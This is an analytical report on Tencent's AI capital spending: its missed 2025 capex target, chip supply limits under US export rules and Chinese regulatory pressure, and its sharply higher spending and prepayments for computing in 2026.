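The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to build their own data centres there. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so it largely spares one of the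 uses Lau had put first in 2025.

On Tencent's earnings call on 18 November, Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" because everyone would have less advanced computing, whether they had rented it or built it abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Training would suffer, and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. According to 卫夕指北, Mitchell said that, because of the recent changes, Tencent was withdrawing from some computing contracts it had already paid for. These withdrawals are good evidence that Tencent had been relying on the kind of capacity the rule covers.

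This shows the limits of Lau's May 2025 argument, but not that he was wrong, because he had promised a few more generations of models and Tencent had since trained Hy3 and Hy4. He told analysts on the November call that the training method for Hy4 was already highly efficient (TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)), yet he still expected a delay. If Tencent lost a third of the computing it used for training, a two-month run would take three months. A loss on that scale is conceivable, since IFP estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

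The outlook for inference was much better. Mitchell said Chinese chips could efficiently run models such as Hy4 Flash, a cheaper version of Hy4, and were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier. He had seen no harm to the cloud business so far, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026).

Tencent charges 95% less for Hy4 Flash than for Hy4, which fits Mitchell's account. But Lau described the Flash models as a way to win customers, so the price may have fallen further than the cost. Mitchell's claim is still believable because inference is easy to divide and Tencent had spent years making its models cheaper to run.

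Lau expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually, and said the industry was advancing very fast. American chips were becoming harder to get. BIS had allowed sales of the H200 to China under certain conditions, but by 19 November Nvidia was no longer shipping it there, Chan reported. For the next Hunyuan, Tencent would have to use the advanced chips it already had, any foreign capacity that was still licensed, and Chinese chips, which its executives had so far praised mainly for inference.

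## The missed spending target of 2025 and how analysts read it

Tencent recorded 79.2 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2025, only 3% more than in 2024, although it had told investors in March that this spending would be a "low teens" percentage of revenue. The first-half figures below are from Tencent's *2025 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2025). The rest are from its annual results, except for the rounded third-quarter payment, which an analyst cited on the November earnings call.

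| Quarter of 2025 | Capex (billion yuan) | Capex payments (billion yuan) | Revenue (billion yuan) | Capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.5 | 23.0 | 180.0 | 15.3% |
| Second | 19.1 | 22.9 | 184.5 | 10.4% |
| Third | 13.0 | 20 | 192.9 | 6.7% |
| Fourth | 19.6 | 22.4 | 194.4 | 10.1% |
| Full year | 79.2 | 88 | 751.8 | 10.5% |

"Low teens" is inexact, but if it meant 13% of revenue, the target was 97.7 billion yuan and Tencent fell short by 18.5 billion, or 19%. Some of the gap arose because revenue grew by 14%, up from 8% the year before. If growth had stayed at 8%, the target would have been about 93 billion and the gap about 14 billion.

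Tencent was on target until the middle of the year. Capex came to 12.8% of revenue in the first half and 8.4% in the second. Operating capex, which includes servers and chips, fell from 26.4 billion yuan in the first quarter to 12 billion in the third. Other capex, such as construction, stayed at about 1 billion a quarter, so delayed building work doesn't explain the miss.

Payments fell much less than capex. John Lo told analysts that Tencent usually has 60 days to pay its server suppliers. That delay explains much of the difference in the third quarter but not in the fourth, when Tencent paid more than the capex it had recorded in either that quarter or the third. Tencent may have been paying older bills or deposits on later deliveries.

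Tencent could easily have afforded to meet the target. After paying for capital expenditure, media content and leases, it had about 183 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, ten times the shortfall.

### The November 2025 call

Lo announced the miss on 13 November 2025, saying that capex for the year would be below the guided range but above the 2024 figure. Alex Yao, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked whether the reason was the availability of AI chips, a change in investment strategy or a change in how many tokens Tencent expected its users to consume. Management said it was chip availability and explicitly rejected the other two explanations.

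Lau probably gave this answer. The online transcript of Tencent's call attributes it to Mitchell, but it also attributes an analyst's question to Ma.

Other evidence from that quarter supports him. Research and development expenses rose by 28% to 22.8 billion yuan, partly because Tencent spent more on infrastructure for AI. It also enlarged the model behind its advertising system. Tencent would probably have done neither if it had lost interest in AI. By December it was also using rented Nvidia chips in Japan, and such rent doesn't normally count as capex. Its AI computing may therefore have grown faster than its capex suggests.

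Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley asked whether Tencent was being too cautious and might lose the market for AI apps to companies with better models or bigger budgets. Both the chatbot Yuanbao and the planned AI agent in WeChat depended on the quality of Tencent's models, yet its capex was low.

Tencent's management said there was "no insufficiency of GPUs for us at this moment". The company had enough for its internal use, but the supply limited what it could sell to outside cloud customers. Management also said that no Chinese company had a decisively better model and that Tencent wasn't really behind.

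### Enough chips for Tencent but not for its customers

Lau also said that cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips. Tencent could still have had enough for internal use, because it served itself first. For example, if it had 100,000 GPUs, needed 90,000 for its own products and models, and had customers who wanted to rent 30,000, it would have enough for itself but turn away two-thirds of the outside demand.

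But how many chips a company needs depends on what it plans to do. Managers who know they can't buy more chips will plan smaller training runs and slower product launches, and will then find they have enough. In November 2025 Tencent described the WeChat agent as being at a very early stage. If it had been ready to offer one to all of WeChat's users, its internal supply might not have looked sufficient. Lau's assurance is good evidence that Tencent could carry out its existing plans, but it leaves open Yu's question of whether those plans were ambitious enough.

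The shortage was mainly a problem in mainland China. *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025) reports that Tencent was still deploying Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in its overseas cloud and gaming operations.

The immediate financial cost was probably small. Revenue from business services, which include the cloud, still grew by a high-teens percentage in 2025. According to KrASIA, the cloud unit made 5 billion yuan of adjusted operating profit that year, less than 2% of the group's total. Even if more chips had doubled the unit's profit, Tencent as a whole would have earned less than 2% more. The greater risk was that customers who couldn't rent GPUs from Tencent would build their systems on a competitor's cloud and stay there.

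Cloud revenue grew faster once Tencent had more computing to sell, rising 35% in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent partly credited its decision to allocate more computing to GPU rental and to selling access to models. WorkBuddy and expansion abroad also contributed, so it is hard to tell from this growth how much the shortage had cost.

### American licences and Chinese pressure

"Chip availability" could mean that the United States wouldn't let Nvidia sell the chips or that China didn't want Tencent to buy them. From April to mid-July 2025, the American licence requirement alone was enough to stop new purchases of the H20.

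Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips just as the US government was relenting. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and in August Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China.

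Nvidia's sales suggest that this pressure mattered. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, although it had some licences by then. She said large orders had never materialised because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

The US government therefore caused the shortage, and the Chinese government probably prolonged it in the autumn. It's impossible to say how much of the 18.5 billion yuan each government accounts for, because Tencent hasn't said what it tried to order or when. Its executives also had an obvious reason not to blame their own government on a public call.

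The next change came too late to affect 2025. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. One H200 can do nearly as much arithmetic as seven H20s. The Commerce Department wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026, with case-by-case review.

This time Chinese officials were the first obstacle. Reuters reported in January that customs officers had been telling agents the H200 could not enter China. Later that month it reported that the government had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. By November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping the chip to China. Tencent needed approval from both the American and Chinese governments, and either could change its mind after Tencent had planned its purchases.

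### Whether Tencent spent too little

Morningstar took the most favourable view of the miss. Its *Tencent Earnings* notes that advertising growth accelerated to 21% in the third quarter of 2025 despite the constraints on buying GPUs. Morningstar thought this helped dispel the concern that American restrictions could derail Tencent's AI plans, and it kept its fair value estimate at HK$800 per share.

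The advertising figures show that the shortage hadn't hurt Tencent's most profitable use of AI. They are weaker evidence about the rest of its plans, because advertising got chips first, so a shortage would affect Hunyuan, Yuanbao and the cloud long before it affected advertising.

Analysts at Citi led by Alicia Yap were only mildly concerned. They called capex "the only possible disappointment if any", according to iTiger's *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*, and praised the company's consistency. Investors seemed to agree. Tencent's shares fell 2.3% the day after the call but were still up 54% for the year, Zhang and Zheng report.

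Spending by Tencent's rivals supports Yu's concern. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. The Financial Times put ByteDance's capex for 2025 at about 150 billion, nearly twice Tencent's. Both companies faced the same American rules and the same Chinese regulator, so a shortage of Nvidia chips can't fully explain why Tencent spent so much less.

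Tencent had fewer ways around the chip shortage than Alibaba or ByteDance. Alibaba designs some of its own AI chips and runs China's largest cloud business, so it had another source of supply and more customers waiting. ByteDance had a much more popular chatbot than Tencent and large operations abroad, where it could use American chips. Tencent's position was partly the result of its own earlier decisions. It had treated cloud GPU rental as a low priority and had been slower to release AI products.

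### Products that need less computing

Tencent's later products suggest that it continued to economise on computing. Xiaowei, the AI assistant in WeChat, had 30 million daily users by November 2026, about 2% of the app's monthly users. It runs on a specialised model that handles images and text at low cost. Management said that Xiaowei would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had earlier that year, even if Tencent opened it to all 1.4 billion users, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

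A specialised model can be much cheaper because it only has to be good at a limited set of tasks, such as finding a shop inside WeChat and placing an order. It will probably do worse on other questions. With so many potential users, Tencent would have had a reason to accept this tradeoff even if it could buy all the chips it wanted, so the design can't be attributed to a shortage of chips alone.

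卫夕指北 quotes Lau as saying that WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of almost all of China's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When Tencent buys such a model's output from its developer, the developer has to supply the chips. Tencent charges for WorkBuddy by the token, and Lau said that some users spent as much as 40,000 yuan a month. Users therefore have a reason not to waste computing, which they don't have with a free chatbot.

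### What the spending of 2026 reveals

In March 2026 Tencent's management acknowledged that limited chip supply had held back the company's spending in 2025. Management had given the same explanation in November, so the March statement was not independent confirmation. Tencent's actions when it could get more equipment are better evidence.

Capex rose to 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure was 527% higher than a year earlier, though the year-earlier quarter was the weakest of 2025. It was also 2.2 times the highest quarterly figure before 2026, recorded at the end of 2024. The market had expected 55.4 billion for the third quarter, according to 凤凰网财经's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026).

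Tencent's capex in the first nine months of 2026 was 166 billion yuan, 87 billion more than if it had spent 13% of revenue, which was roughly its old plan. Making up the 18.5 billion yuan shortfall from 2025, if a shortage had delayed those purchases, could account for only about a fifth of the excess. Tencent must also have decided that it needed far more computing than it had planned for in 2025.

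Tencent had new reasons to want more computing capacity. WorkBuddy launched in March 2026 and soon needed large amounts of inference, and Hunyuan had improved enough to attract more use. Supply had also changed, as Chinese chips became better at inference and Tencent kept adding capacity from domestic suppliers. The surge therefore supports management's claim that it would have bought more in 2025, but it also suggests that Yu was right to ask whether the plan was too small.

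Speaking to shareholders in May 2026, Ma sounded less comfortable than his executives had in November 2025, and he used the image of a leaking ship. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance that Tencent wasn't really behind. A lack of chips may not have been the cause, though, since Tencent had only just rebuilt the infrastructure it uses to train Hunyuan.

Capex doesn't include all of the new spending. Tencent also prepaid suppliers for computing, and it counts these prepayments in operating cash flow, separately from capex payments. The second-quarter cash figures below are from AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings*, and the third-quarter figures are from 郑 (2026), *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*. Each prepayment figure is the difference between free cash flow with and without the prepayments.

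| Billion yuan | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Capex payments | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| Prepayments for computing | 51.4 | 86.0 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without the prepayments | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Net cash at end of quarter | 58.2 | −13.7 |

Tencent prepaid about 137 billion yuan in six months, far more than its capex for all of 2025. Some of this money may appear as capex when suppliers deliver equipment. Some was probably for rented computing, since Tencent began withdrawing from prepaid contracts after the US government restricted overseas rental in November 2026.

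Tencent had 146.9 billion yuan of net cash at the end of March and was in net debt by the end of September. It also cut its share buybacks to about HK$7 billion in the third quarter, according to 卫夕指北. Mitchell said prepayments had been abnormally high and would fall, and that some might be reversed in certain quarters. He expected quarterly cash capex to stay near its peak through 2027.

Tencent's AI costs in 2026 are the best argument that its restraint in 2025 was sensible. Its new AI products reduced adjusted operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. UBS had estimated AI-related operating spending at about 16 billion yuan before the results, and Guosen Securities had cut its forecasts of adjusted profit by 2% for 2026, 9% for 2027 and 12% for 2028, according to 凤凰网财经. By 18 November, Tencent's shares had fallen about 40% that year. AI spending alone can't explain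 the fall, but investors clearly weren't rewarding Tencent for its bolder spending.

Lau said in November 2026 that equipment was expensive and would remain so in 2027, before becoming much cheaper in 2028. If it was also cheaper in 2025, Tencent delayed some of its purchases until prices were higher. But he also said efficiency was doubling every year, so a chip bought in 2026 could do more from its first day than the same chip could have done in 2025. Whether the delay saved money depends on which effect was larger, and Tencent hasn't published the prices it paid.
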